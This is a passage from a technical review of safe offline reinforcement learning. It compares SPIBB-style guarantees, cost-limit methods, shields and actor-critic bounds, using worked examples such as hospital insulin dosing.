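| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A million records is an average of 8,000 for each of the 125 pairs. Even then, the Hoeffding version closed only a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The variance-based version closed more than two fifths with the same guarantee. Halving the permitted loss to 4 reduced their returns to 30.9 and 33.2, respectively. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduced them much less, to 31.9 and 34.9.

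DUIPI looks best, and its bound is close to its actual performance. But the bound assumes that action-values are normally distributed, ignores correlations between their errors, and uses a linear approximation to propagate the variance. With up to 50,000 records, the algorithm only reproduced the baseline with the random actions removed.

### Splitting transitions into yes-or-no steps

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the factor 2^|S| from the logarithm by rewriting the environment in the proof. Suppose that after a given dose, glucose ends up low with probability 0.1, in range with 0.6, high with 0.2 and very high with 0.1. One can replace this single transition with a chain of questions:

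1. Is it low? The probability of yes is 0.1.
2. If not, is it in range? The probability is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67.
3. If not, is it high rather than very high? The probability is 0.2 / 0.3, again 0.67.

The intermediate states have no reward, no discounting and only one action, so every policy's return stays the same. Each step in a chain has two possible outcomes, which leaves four sets of outcomes to consider instead of 2^|S|. The chains increase the number of state-action pairs to as many as about |S|² |A|, but this number appears only inside the logarithm. The user never builds the chains and runs SPIBB on the original data as before, but with a lower threshold for the same guarantee.

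Wienhöft and colleagues derive a second bound from the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a single yes-or-no probability more exactly than Weissman's inequality does. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, four actions and a permitted loss of 10 per cent of V_max, the thresholds are:

| Bound | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB theorem (2019) | 100 million | 900 million |
| Yes-or-no steps, Weissman's inequality (2023) | 21 million | 27 million |
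| Yes-or-no steps, beta distribution (2023) | 16 million | 22 million |

The data requirement now grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so the reduction is largest in large environments. In the 25-state gridworld, the formulas give a threshold 1.8 to 2.6 times lower, which is consistent with the measured reduction in data of about half.

The method needs no knowledge about the environment beyond what SPIBB needs. It shares SPIBB's difficulty with sparse data, because later questions in a chain apply only to records for which every earlier answer was no. It also does not reduce the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², which multiplies the data requirement by 400 at γ = 0.95 and by 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

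### Using known structure

Engelen and colleagues keep the threshold and pool the records of state-action pairs that share transition probabilities. The user does not need to know these probabilities. The method labels each transition and treats two pairs as equivalent if their transitions have the same set of labels. If 100 squares of an icy grid share one chance of slipping, the requirement falls from 16 million records per pair to 160,000 per square.

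Their other technique removes actions before the learner uses any data. For every state it computes two values, one assuming the worst possible next state always occurs and one assuming the best always does. An action is useless if its best case is below the worst case of another action in the same state. In one of their examples, a state has an action that guarantees a return of at least 0 and another that leads only to states worth −191 or less, even in the best case. The learner can delete the second action, however few records it has. The technique requires knowing the rewards and which next states are possible.

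A sharper version of the deletion test, which uses a solver for systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, proved impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that it could not delete a single pair in the gridworld, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

Engelen and colleagues compared the methods with standard SPIBB on five small benchmarks, using 1,024 random datasets of each size and a threshold of 200:

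- Pooling records reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in the gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.
- Deleting actions saved about two orders of magnitude in a taxi task and in Pac-Man, and made no difference in the other three.
- The taxi task was the only one where both techniques applied, and there the combination did best.

These savings apply to the data needed to reach a given performance at a fixed threshold, so they do not show that anyone obtained a useful guarantee with a hundredth of the data.

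In three of the five benchmarks, some datasets led to policies worse than the baseline, and pooling made these losses more severe because one wrong estimate affects many states. Engelen and colleagues point out that all losses stayed within the permitted loss, ζ. In rock-paper-scissors, however, ζ was 41.36, which is more than any policy could lose. The game has 20 rounds worth between −1 and 1 each, so two returns can differ by at most 40. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced ζ to 19.09 and suppressed the bad runs.

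### Tuning knobs or loose bounds?

One can conclude that N∧ and ε are only tuning parameters and that the theorems have no bearing on the policies people actually compute. Practice in the literature supports this view. Wienhöft and colleagues note that the required sample size is usually too large for applications, so researchers set it as a free parameter instead. Scholl and colleagues used thresholds of 7 and 10 in their main comparison, and δ = 1 for the soft algorithms. The heuristic versions also beat the proven ones, so having a proof does not predict which algorithm does best.

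Alternatively, the algorithms may be reliable and the bounds loose. In the Wet Chicken test, the bounds held in all 10,000 runs, although they could have failed in up to 100. Even the worst runs averaged a higher return than the baseline, at least about eight points above the guaranteed 21.5.

Part of this slack comes from the bound on the error in the estimated probabilities. For an action with four equally likely next states, the total error is typically about 1.4 / √N, while the bound in the 100-state example is 12.5 / √N. Some of that margin is necessary because the bound has to hold for all 400 state-action pairs at once. The proof adds more slack by assuming that the errors at every step are harmful in the same direction. It also adds the errors of the new policy and the baseline, although much of this error would cancel because the two policies share many actions.

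The evidence suggests that the bounds are loose but correctly predict the direction of the effects. In the experiments, higher thresholds and smaller budgets made the policies safer, as the formulas predict. The serious limitation is that, at realistic data sizes, the theorems can't tell users which threshold is safe. A threshold of 20 was safe in Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, while 200 was too low for some datasets in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks a threshold because it worked elsewhere is relying on the new environment being similar, and has no basis for quoting a confidence level of 1 − δ.

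An organisation that needs a numerical guarantee can often get one with less data from the held-out test, because the test's data requirement does not depend on the number of states. In the earlier example with 24 hourly doses, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an equal mixture of the new policy and the baseline needs about 35,000 patients to reduce the t-test's margin on the difference in return to 0.1 at δ = 0.1. With only 10 per cent of the new policy in the mixture, the same formula gives about 45 patients, though the normal approximation is doubtful with so few, and such a small change in policy brings only a small gain.

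### The effect of a cost signal

Adding a cost signal to the reward barely increases the number of records the guarantees require. The tighter bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues apply to both signals.

The margin is a problem because the theorems express it as a fraction of V_max, which for a cost is the return if every step is harmful. Suppose patients under the existing policy have low glucose in one hour out of 100, with γ = 0.99. The cost return is then 1 and V_max is 100. A margin of 10 per cent of V_max would let the cost return rise from 1 to 11, which a hospital would not consider safe. Even a guarantee that low glucose at most doubles needs a margin of 1 per cent, and therefore 100 times as many records as the 10 per cent margin does. With MO-SPIBB, this guarantee needs a budget of 0.0001, the smallest that Satija and colleagues tried.

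The variance-based error function can recover most of this. In the earlier example, where the cost is zero in 99 per cent of cases, it needs roughly 90 times fewer records than Hoeffding's for the same error, once records are plentiful. It applies only to the repaired algorithm, and only if the returns are independent.

Using known structure requires more care when there is a cost. Pooling still works for the transition probabilities, but deleting actions does not carry over directly because the test of Engelen and colleagues uses only reward. For example, the test might delete a smaller insulin dose because it is certain to give fewer hours in range, even if it is the only action that prevents dangerous lows.

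## What if cost must stay below a fixed limit?

Suppose patients under a hospital's existing policy have three hours of low glucose on average, and a new rule allows only two. SPIBB, MO-SPIBB and the held-out test cannot ensure that a new policy meets this limit, because they all fall back on the baseline when there is too little data, and the baseline exceeds the limit. The hospital needs evidence that the new policy's cost return is at most τ = 2.

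### Certifying a limit

In a short remark, Satija and colleagues sketch how SPIBB could supply this evidence. SPIBB's theorem limits the error in the estimated difference between the new policy and the baseline. Written for a cost, it implies

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_b) − [ J_C(π_b, M̂) − J_C(π, M̂) ] + ξ.

The term in square brackets is the reduction in cost that the estimated model M̂ predicts, and ξ is the theorem's error margin. The baseline's true cost return is unknown, but the average cost among recorded patients plus a term from Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on it. If the right-hand side is at most τ, the new policy meets the limit with high probability. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found", as other Seldonian algorithms do.

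With a limit of 2 and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Upper bound on the baseline's cost | Predicted saving | Error margin ξ | Upper bound on the new cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | certified |
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | no solution found |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 | no solution found |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | certified |

In the last row, the baseline is well below the limit, so the new policy may cause slightly more low glucose than the baseline does.

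Shrinking SPIBB's error margin takes far more data than estimating the baseline's cost. If every stay lasts 24 hours and γ = 0.99, no patient's cost return can exceed 21.4. With about 17,000 patients, the allowance for error in the baseline's estimated cost then falls to 0.2 at 95 per cent confidence. But SPIBB's theorem requires about 46 billion records per state-action pair for a margin of 0.5 in an environment with 100 states and four actions.

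The lemma behind the theorem also gives a way to check the limit with less data, though Satija and colleagues do not mention it. According to the lemma, the true return of any permitted policy is within ξ/2 of its estimated return. The hospital could therefore ignore the baseline and add ξ/2 to the new policy's estimated cost to bound its true cost. If that estimate is 1.2, ξ/2 can be as large as 0.8, which takes about 4.5 billion records per pair. That is a tenth of the data, but still more than the hospital could collect.

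MO-SPIBB's guarantee cannot certify a limit below the baseline's cost, because it only restricts how far the cost can rise and leaves out any predicted reduction. The held-out test is more practical. The hospital only has to compare the upper bound on the candidate's cost with the known limit τ instead of the baseline's recorded average.

If the answer is "no solution found", the hospital still has a policy that breaks the rule. It may then have to collect more data or change its practice on medical grounds alone.

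### A game between a policy and a price

The method that Le, Voloshin and Yue published in 2019, which often failed on the MO-SPIBB grids, starts from the limit and does not refer to the baseline's performance. It treats the constrained Markov decision process as a game over the quantity

L(π, p) = J_R(π) − p · [ J_C(π) − τ ],

where p ≥ 0 is a price on cost. One player chooses the policy to make L as large as possible, and the other chooses the price to make it as small as possible. The price therefore rises while the cost return is above the limit and falls while it is below. At any fixed price, the policy player has an ordinary task with the single reward r − p · (c − (1 − γ)τ), which any batch learning algorithm can attempt.

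Suppose that only two policies exist and the limit is 2:

| | Reward return | Cost return | L at p = 1 | L at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Bold policy | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The bold policy scores higher until the penalty per unit of cost reaches 5/3, after which the cautious one does. No penalty yields a single policy whose cost exactly meets the limit, so the players keep switching. The solution mixes the two policies, using the bold one for one patient in three. Its cost return is exactly 2 and its reward return is about 6.7. The limit holds only on average, because a third of the patients get a policy with twice the permitted cost.

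In practice the game runs in rounds, and the learner returns the average of all the policies it has played. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that each round of the 2019 method requires two runs of a learning algorithm and four off-policy evaluations. They warn that evaluation errors can accumulate across rounds. Their own version needs only one learning run per round and no separate evaluation.

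They prove that their version reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount η by switching. This does not mean that the policy keeps the limit. The algorithm needs a highest price, p_max, and the definition of the equilibrium implies only that the cost return exceeds τ by at most

2η / (p_max − p*),

where p* is the price that balances the game. In the example p* is 5/3, so with a highest price of 5 and η = 0.5 the cost return is at most 2.3. With a highest price of 1, the bold policy always wins and the cost return is 4. Chemingui and colleagues argue that any bounded range of prices gives the same solution, which this example contradicts.

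The theorem also averages the learning algorithm's error over all possible datasets, so it does not guarantee that the procedure works on a single dataset with probability 1 − δ.

### Concentrability

Both players depend on estimates, which are reliable only for behaviour that the data cover. The usual measure of coverage is concentrability. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, assume that there is a finite number K such that

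d^π(s, a) ≤ K · d^π_b(s, a)

for every state, every action and every policy under consideration. The smallest such K is the concentrability.

K is at least 100 if clinicians give a large dose to 1 per cent of the patients in some state, a new policy gives it to all of them, and both policies reach the state equally often. If a later state arises only after two such doses in a row, the new policy may reach it 10,000 times as often as the clinicians do. If the clinicians never give the dose, K is infinite.

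Error bounds of this type grow with √(K/n), where n is the number of recorded steps. Yang and colleagues prove one for neural networks that also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² and grows with the size of the network. With γ = 0.99, K = 100 and a three-layer network of 20,000 parameters, the error term falls below the largest possible cost return only at about 600 billion recorded steps, so with fewer steps the bound excludes no possible cost. This calculation leaves out a constant that the theorem does not specify.

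Satija and colleagues object that the 2019 guarantee needs a K that covers every policy, including those that change over time, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. K compares policies, so it does not itself depend on the number of records. But a small dataset lacks many state-action pairs that the baseline would eventually visit, so the ratio to the recorded frequencies is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

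More recent analyses assume only that the data cover the best policy. This assumption is much weaker, but data from an unsafe baseline can easily violate it, since the best policy within the limit may consist largely of treatments that the clinicians seldom chose. SPIBB avoids the assumption by copying the baseline where coverage is poor, which is not an option when the baseline is unsafe.

### Correcting the baseline with a shield

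Galesloot and colleagues remove the dangerous actions from the baseline before SPIBB starts. They use a shield, a filter that blocks actions whose risk is too high. Earlier shields for reinforcement learning mostly assumed a known model of the dangers. This one uses the batch data, a list of unsafe states to avoid, a list of target states to reach, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It works as follows:

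1. Estimate each transition probability and put an interval around it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval extends √( log(2/δ_T) / (2 N(s, a)) ) to either side, where δ_T is the allowed error probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each state and action, compute the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, with the worst probabilities in the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards.
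3. Ban every action whose worst-case chance of failure is θ or more.
4. Correct the baseline by setting the banned actions to zero and dividing their probability equally among the remaining actions.
5. Run SPIBB with the corrected baseline and treat the banned actions as uncertain, so that their probability stays at zero.

On an icy grid of 64 squares, there are four actions, and each can lead to up to three next squares. With δ = 0.1, the interval extends 0.22 to either side at 100 records and 0.07 at 1,000. In the example below, a state has three actions, the only danger is in the next step, and θ = 0.2.

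| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Records | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Estimated risk | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Corrected baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The third action's estimated risk is well below the threshold, and the shield blocks it only because the estimate is uncertain. With four times as many records, its worst-case risk would be about 0.17 and the shield would allow it. In some experiments, the corrected baseline therefore got worse as the datasets grew.

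With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the threshold can be followed by some way of continuing that keeps the chance of failure at or below θ, but the learned policy may continue differently. Suppose that an action has a 10 per cent chance of failure and otherwise leaves the process in the same state, from which another action leads safely to the target. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action every time, so a policy could take it ten times and have a 65 per cent chance of failure. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. The shield therefore does not enforce a limit on the cost return, even if entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1.

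The reward guarantee changes too, because it is now relative to the corrected baseline's return. If the old policy earned much of its reward through dangerous actions, the new one may earn less. Galesloot and colleagues apply SPIBB's guarantee to the corrected baseline without a new proof, but the original proof assumes that the baseline collected the data, and the corrected baseline did not.

### What the shield achieved

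The experiments used four benchmarks: random environments with five traps, the Wet Chicken river task, the icy grid, and a simplified Pac-Man with two ghosts and 117,649 states. For each dataset size, Galesloot and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets, trained policies with and without the shield, and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent. They tested SPIBB and DUIPI, which penalises uncertain action-values.

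On small datasets, both methods generally did better with the shield, and the gain was larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield had a higher return than the average run without one, at every dataset size. On the icy grid, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative return. With little data, their policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. On large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

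Part of this gain comes from extra information, since the unshielded methods had no information about which states were unsafe. The baselines also left much room for improvement, because they gave half their weight to uniformly random actions in three benchmarks and, by the stated formula, 95 per cent in Wet Chicken.

Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often the policies failed. They infer safety indirectly from returns, because only unsafe states have negative rewards. A negative return proves that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive return may enter one too.

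The formal guarantee probably mattered little on small datasets. On the icy grid, an action that could lead straight into a hole needs at least 120 records before its worst-case risk can fall below 0.2. In Pac-Man, where θ was 0.01, an action that could lead straight to a ghost needs at least 80,000 records. When no action in a state passes, the algorithm keeps the one closest to the threshold and any others of nearly equal risk, which is sensible but not covered by any theorem.

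### Neural networks with a cost limit

Researchers who train neural networks under a cost limit mostly compare them on DSRL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots and cars. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the usual test in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. After training on the fixed data, they run the policy in the simulator, add up the cost of each episode without discounting, and divide the average by the limit. The policy counts as safe if the result is 1 or less. They average over three training runs with 20 episodes each.

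Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, simplifies the algorithm covered by their proof. After every ten training steps, it randomly picks one of five cost-penalty weights between 0 and 5, with probabilities that it adjusts during training. It returns the last policy instead of the average, which saves memory, but the proof doesn't cover the last policy. In the game with two policies, the last policy would be the bold one about a third of the time.

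O3SRL nevertheless stayed within a cost limit of 5 on all eight robot tasks in the main test, and within a limit of 10 on six of seven others. When the maximum penalty weight was 2 instead of 5, the method exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks, in one case by a factor of 13. This agrees with the formula for the excess cost, but not with the claim that any range of penalty weights works.

LexiSafe, from Yang and colleagues, trains in stages, first lowering the cost while staying close to the recorded behaviour, then raising the reward with a penalty on cost. Their theorem bounds the cost after the first stage by the limit plus the error term with √K, but it does not cover the final policy, which is the one a user would deploy. They suggest adjusting the penalty in the second stage using the average cost in batches of recorded data, which reflects the old policy's cost more than the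 new one's. Yang and colleagues selected 12 tasks from the benchmark for their comparison, and LexiSafe stayed within the limit on all of them.

They also tested a version that handles several costs on a driving task, where the car had to avoid crashes and keep its speed down. Training in stages satisfied both limits. Using a weighted sum of reward and costs did not produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight they tried, from 10 to 5,000 relative to speeding.

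*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces B2R, which discards every recorded trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit and imitates the rest. Its network predicts each action from recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned and the remaining cost budget. Few trajectories use exactly the permitted cost, so B2R relabels the other safe ones to start with the same budget that the network will have in use. With a limit of 10, a trajectory with a total cost of 4 starts with a budget of 10 and ends with 6 left.

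B2R stayed within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. Su and colleagues call their theoretical analysis initial and base it on simplified assumptions. Selecting trajectories by their outcome is risky when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if a treatment has a cost of 30 half the time and no cost otherwise, a limit of 10 removes all the bad outcomes from the data, and the network learns to imitate a treatment with an expected cost of 15. If every baseline trajectory breaks the limit, the network has no data to imitate.

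All these methods need the limit before training. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SDGD, which lets the user set the limit after training and even change it during an episode. SDGD uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan of future states and actions in many small steps. The model receives the limit as an input and learns to produce plans whose cost stays within it, while a separate reward predictor pushes the plans towards higher returns.

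This push can raise the cost, because plans with high returns are often costly. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the predictor's training target whenever a trajectory incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the system carries out before it plans again. Their analysis shows that, to a first approximation, the penalty reduces the added cost if avoiding early costs also lowers the total, but it does not bound the cost itself. SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 of 38 tasks and had the highest reward among the safe methods on 21.

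| Method | What the theory covers | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| O3SRL, Chemingui and colleagues | approximate equilibrium, for a version that averages its policies | 14 of 15 |
| LexiSafe, Yang and colleagues | cost after the first stage, if concentrability is finite | 12 of 12 |
| B2R, Su and colleagues | safety under simplified assumptions | 35 of 38 |
| SDGD, Chen and colleagues | a reduction in added cost, to a first approximation | 36 of 38 |

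These counts make the methods look more dependable than they are. On one drone task, O3SRL's average cost was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three runs. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the permitted amount. An organisation trains a policy once, so it could get one that exceeds the limit as the third did.

Results also differ between papers. FISOR, a 2024 method that aims for zero violations, had costs of 1.28 and 2.52 times the limit of 5 on two tasks in tests by Chemingui and colleagues. Keswani and colleagues tested it on the same tasks with the same limit and measured costs of 0 and 0.55 times the limit.

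The benchmark is a weak test of how well a method uses a given budget. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, is trained to avoid every future violation, without using the limit. It still met the limit on all 26 tasks they tested, although the spread on one task again implies a run at nearly twice the limit.

None of these methods guarantees at least as much reward as the old policy, unlike the actor-critic method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, which competes with a reference policy. Their success on the benchmark also depends on settings, such as O3SRL's highest penalty on cost, that a hospital could not tune from its records, just as it could not tune SPIBB's threshold. The hospital would need a held-out test to decide whether the resulting policy meets the limit.

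## Do the guarantees carry over to large state spaces and neural networks?

SPIBB and MO-SPIBB count how often each state-action pair appears in the data, but in a large problem almost no state appears twice. The insulin study describes a patient by more than 70 features. Even ten features with five levels each give 9.8 million combinations, so nearly every state-action pair has one record or none. SPIBB then treats every action as uncertain and returns the baseline policy, which is safe but gives the hospital no improvement. The sepsis study avoided this by sorting patients into 750 clusters, but this treats different patients in the same cluster as identical.

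### Counting similar records

Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *SPIBB-DQN* (2019), replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also gives credit for records of similar states. Their method builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action-values from recorded steps. An ordinary DQN moves its estimate for each recorded step towards the reward plus γ times the highest action-value in the next state. SPIBB-DQN uses this target instead:

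r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + p · max Q(s′, a′) ].

The sum is over the uncertain actions in the next state s′, the maximum is over the other actions, and p is the baseline's total probability of taking one of those other actions. In the earlier state with three actions, an ordinary DQN would value the next step at 3.0, an estimate based on two records. SPIBB-DQN would value it at 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.72.

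Each record of the same action adds max(0, 1 − 5d) to the pseudo-count, where d is the distance between the two states. A record at distance 0.1 adds 0.5, and one at distance 0.2 or more adds nothing.

The main test used a simulated helicopter with nine thrusts, which has to reach a good landing area without going too fast. Laroche and Tachet des Combes generated 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 policies on each. With 10,000 recorded steps, ordinary DQN scored −0.5 on average, well below the baseline, and its worst tenth of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. RaMDP, which penalises rare actions, stayed far below the baseline at every setting.

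Ordinary DQN was also unstable. It produced very different policies when trained repeatedly on the same dataset, depending only on the random numbers used in training. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, half of all actions were replaced by random ones. The baseline scored about 78, SPIBB-DQN over 90 and DQN 33. On a third task, Pendulum, the improvement was marginal.

SPIBB's theorem does not cover pseudo-counts, because it needs actual repetitions of a state-action pair, whereas a pseudo-count assumes that nearby states respond alike. The choice of distance also matters more as the number of features grows. If 70 features each vary evenly between 0 and 1, two random patients are typically about 3.4 apart, so with the helicopter's formula almost no record would count towards another patient. Laroche and Tachet des Combes chose tasks where plain distance makes sense, and left images and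 other complex inputs to future work. Simão and colleagues mention a later continuous-state benchmark in which SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB were clearly more reliable than RaMDP and a stronger version of DQN, and Soft-SPIBB did especially well.

### Factored structure

Some large state spaces consist of many small parts, each of which depends directly on only a few others. Suppose a network has 20 computers, each either running or down, and each with its own agent that may restart it. Whether a computer runs in the next step depends only on its own condition, the condition of its two neighbours and its agent's choice. The network has about a million states and a million joint actions, or a trillion state-action pairs. But these four variables have only 16 combinations for each computer, so 320 probabilities describe how the whole network changes. Each recorded step also supplies one record per computer,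 so a thousand steps give 20,000 records, an average of about 62 per combination.

Simão and Spaan (2019) applied this idea to SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*. In the thesis *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023), the resulting algorithms need orders of magnitude less data than algorithms that ignore the structure. They can also improve the policy in states that never occur in the data, because the parts of those states occur in other states that do. Simão considers both when the user knows which parts influence which and when the algorithm has to learn this from the data.

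Policy iteration still visits every state, so the computation stays large even with less data. Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) therefore plan only in the states the agent reaches. Their method, MCTS-SPIBB, simulates many possible futures from the current state and uses them to choose an action. They prove that its choices converge to SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations grows. In the limit, it therefore has the same guarantee as SPIBB, and it needs as much data.

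With many agents, choosing an action in even a single state is hard, because the learner would have to compare a million joint actions. In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) split the total value into terms that each involve only a few agents. Two standard algorithms can then search for the best joint action without listing every possibility. Max-Plus lets neighbouring agents exchange messages about the value of their options, and Variable Elimination settles one agent's choice at a time. The researchers restricted each agent's actions so that the joint action follows SPIBB's rule. They tested the method on a computer network like the one above and on parcel delivery by several drones, and it worked in domains too large for existing methods.

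Bianchi (2024) also describes SDP-SPIBB, which limits policy updates to the relevant states and actions. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on tree search and policy iteration. All these methods give guarantees for only a single reward. The saving in data comes from the transitions, which reward and cost share, so a factored MO-SPIBB should save just as much data, but nobody appears to have built one.

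### Two critics that assume the worst

A patient's glucose, drugs and organ functions do not split into nearly independent parts, so a hospital would need a method that works with general function approximators such as neural networks. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) propose such a method, the Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. WSAC protects both reward and cost by evaluating every candidate policy on the worst values that are plausible given the data, without using counts.

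An actor-critic method has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates action-values. WSAC has one critic for reward and one for cost. Two quantities define them. For a policy π and a value function f,

change(π, f) = the average over recorded steps of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π might take in state s. This is the improvement that f predicts if π rather than the baseline makes the decision. The other quantity, mismatch(f), measures how badly f contradicts the data. A correct action-value equals, on average, the recorded reward (or cost) plus γ times the value of the next state under π. The mismatch is the largest average deviation from this equation under any weighting of the records in a chosen set W.

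In each round, WSAC takes three steps:

1. The reward critic f_R minimises change(π, f) + β · mismatch(f). It looks for values that make the new policy appear as poor as possible without contradicting the data too much.
2. The cost critic f_C maximises Λ · change(π, f) − β · mismatch(f), so it makes the new policy appear as costly as possible.
3. The actor looks for a policy with a high score, defined as change(π, f_R) − Λ · max(0, change(π, f_C)).

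If clinicians never gave a certain dose, a critic can assign it the lowest possible reward and the highest possible cost without fitting the records any worse, so the actor avoids it. The larger β is, the more closely the critics must fit the data. With β = 0 they don't have to fit it at all, and flexible enough critics rate every departure from the baseline poorly. Lowering β therefore has much the same effect as raising SPIBB's threshold.

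The penalty weight Λ applies only when the estimated cost exceeds the baseline's. With Λ = 10 and invented estimates per step, the scores might be:

| Policy | Change in reward | Change in cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheaper and slightly better | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Slightly better but costlier | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Much better but costlier | +0.20 | +0.01 | 0.10 |

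Reducing cost earns no credit, so it cannot make up for a loss of reward. But a large gain in reward can still outweigh extra cost, and here the last policy ranks highest.

### Why the best score is safe

Theorem 4.1 of Wei and colleagues applies to the policy with the highest score when data are unlimited. It assumes that the critics can represent the true action-values of every candidate policy and that the baseline is one of the candidates. Write J̄_R(π) = (1 − γ) J_R(π) and J̄_C(π) = (1 − γ) J_C(π) for the average reward and cost per step, both between 0 and 1. The proof goes as follows:

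1. With the true action-values of π in place of f, change(π, f) is exactly J̄_R(π) − J̄_R(π_b) for reward and J̄_C(π) − J̄_C(π_b) for cost. This is the performance difference lemma with the roles reversed. MO-SPIBB's version combines the states that the new policy visits with the baseline's values, while this one combines the states that the baseline visits with the new policy's values.
2. The true values have no mismatch, so each critic could have chosen them. The reward critic chose something at least as gloomy, and so did the cost critic. A policy's score is therefore never higher than J̄_R(π) − J̄_R(π_b) − Λ · max(0, J̄_C(π) − J̄_C(π_b)).
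3. Copying the baseline scores zero whatever the critics believe, because π then makes the same decisions as the data.
4. The best policy scores at least as much as the baseline, which is at least zero.

Together these give

J̄_R(π) − J̄_R(π_b) ≥ Λ · max(0, J̄_C(π) − J̄_C(π_b)) ≥ 0.

The reward is therefore no lower than the baseline's. Any extra cost is at most the gain in reward divided by Λ, and so at most 1/Λ, because the average reward cannot rise by more than 1.

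The result holds for every β, so a user who chooses the wrong degree of pessimism loses improvement but not safety. The choice of Λ needs more care. In the earlier example with low glucose in one of every 100 hours and γ = 0.99, Λ = 10 lets the cost return rise from 1 to 11. Keeping the cost return from more than doubling requires Λ = 100. But if the reward can only improve by 0.05 per step, Λ = 10 limits the rise in the cost return to 0.5.

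### The theorem for finite data

A real learner has N recorded steps and cannot find the best-scoring policy exactly. WSAC updates its policy over many rounds and returns an equal mixture of all the policies along the way. Theorem 5.2 compares this mixture π with a reference policy π_ref, which may be the baseline or another policy that the user can supply. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J̄_R(π_ref) − J̄_R(π) ≤ O( ε_stat + K₂ √ε₁ ) + ε_opt

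J̄_C(π) − J̄_C(π_ref) ≤ O( ε_stat + K₂ √ε₁ ) + ε_opt + V_max / Λ.

The O hides a constant that Wei and colleagues do not specify. The other terms are:

- K₂, a limit on the root mean square of the weights in W, which measures how well the data cover the reference policy;
- ε₁, the error that remains when the critics fit a policy's values as well as they can;
- ε_opt, the error from stopping after a finite number of policy updates, which shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue;
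- ε_stat, the error from limited data, whose main part is V_max K₂ √( log( |F| |Π| |W| / δ ) / N ), where |F|, |Π| and |W| are the numbers of value functions, policies and weightings to choose from.

The theorem also assumes that the records are independent draws, which successive hours of one patient's stay are not.

The allowance for cost is now V_max/Λ instead of 1/Λ. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless Λ exceeds 100, and limiting the rise in cost to 0.01 per step requires Λ = 10,000. A larger Λ widens the range of the scores, so with standard update rules, the number of rounds needed for a given ε_opt grows roughly with the square of Λ.

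These formulas depend on the size of the networks instead of the number of states. Suppose the policy and the two critics each have 20,000 32-bit parameters. If we ignore the hidden constant and assume perfect coverage, ε_stat falls below 1 only at about 13 billion recorded steps. Average rewards can differ by at most 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for smaller datasets.

### Where the algorithm and the proof part ways

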